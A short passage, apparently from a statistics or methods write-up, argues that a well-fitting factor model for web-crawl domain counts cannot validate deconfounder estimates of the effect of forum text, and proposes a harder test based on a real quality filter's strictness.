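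A good fit to the domain counts would not be evidence for or against an estimate. Suppose the designers repeat the first set with the same counts and the same z but reverse the recipe, so that z now raises agreement as much as it lowered it before. The factor model, the substitute and the predictive score stay the same, because none of them uses the outcome. The true effect of forum text is still 2 points, but the ordinary regression's estimate changes from 4.5 to −0.5, and that of the deconfounder with a light penalty changes from 3.9 to −0.1. The predictive score therefore cannot show whether either estimate is right, and neither can accurate predictions for further confounded models.

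Drawing z from a formula makes the test easier for the deconfounder, because the counts then follow a factor model by design. A harder test could use the strictness of a real quality filter, applied to a real web crawl, as z. Stricter filtering would change the domain counts in a curved and uneven way, and the analysts would have to find a factor model for those counts without knowing its form.
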